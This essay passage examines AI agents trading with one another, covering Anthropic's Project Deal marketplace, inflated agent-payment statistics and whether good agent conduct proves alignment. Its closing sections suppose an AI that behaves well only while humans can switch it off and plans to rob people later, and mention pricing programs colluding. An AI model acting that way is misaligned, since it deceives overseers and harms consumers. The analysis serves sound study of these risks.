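Some developers want huge numbers of their agents to work together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that he wanted a network of billions of the company's Muse agents (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). It's unclear what the agents would do together. If competing shops used them to set prices, a market with thousands of sellers might behave as if it had far fewer.

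### Agents that buy and sell

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco employees. Over one week, agents for 69 people closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

Some employees had a stronger model than others. Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and it paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal's value of about $22. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. The agents traded peacefully, but peaceful trade between unequal agents can steadily move money from the owners of weaker agents to the owners of stronger ones. Owners who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to complain or look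 for a better agent.

Sellers could exploit shopping agents in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on how online platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit the agents' biases. The platforms and sellers end up helping each other at shoppers' expense without ever making an agreement.

Headline figures greatly overstate how much agents trade with one another outside such trials. Many of these figures come from x402, a system that lets software pay for data or computing power with cryptocurrency. It has recorded hundreds of millions of payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count is a poor measure of use, because fake payments cost almost nothing to make and the public record doesn't show who controls them.

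Attempts to remove the fake or irrelevant payments leave small sums:

- Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, starts with a reported $24 million over 30 days. Only $3 million of it appeared in blockchain records, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed payments that people seemed to be making to themselves. Levine is an investor in the field, so he has little reason to understate it.
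- TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?* estimates that agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of $25.6 million in screened purchases, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The test may miss agents that keep buying one service at one price.
- Bitquery, which examined payments on several blockchains in August 2026, found that nine-tenths of the money never went near an agent. Most of it came from a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains.

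The genuine payments are also a poor test of whether agents keep their promises. On Base, one of the main blockchains for agent payments, the median payment was about half a cent, so there was little to gain by cheating. The buyer also pays for each purchase separately, so these records contain no evidence about deals where one side delivers now and waits months for its money, in which trust matters more.

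### Owners, courts and off switches

Agents in real use can do actual harm, which few experiments allow. For example, drivers paid more for petrol, and charities received false claims. The agents also often have different owners with conflicting interests, whereas in a simulation such as Emergence World one team sets up every agent.

But these agents work for people and companies that courts can punish. A shopping agent may be honest because its developer trained it well, because its owner fears a lawsuit, or because honesty is advantageous. Only the last reason would support the convergence claim, and a record of completed purchases can't show which reason applies.

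Humans can also switch the agents off. When a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours in early 2026, its agents could return only after their owners logged them in again. An AI that planned to rob humans once it was safe would have good reason to behave well under these conditions, so good behavior now is weak evidence of how AIs would behave if nobody could switch them off.

Bad behavior can be more informative than good behavior, because it happens despite the agents' owners and the law. Much of the bad behavior in the AI Village came from confusion, which better models may fix. But the collusion among pricing programs required no mistake, and more capable agents may be better at colluding.
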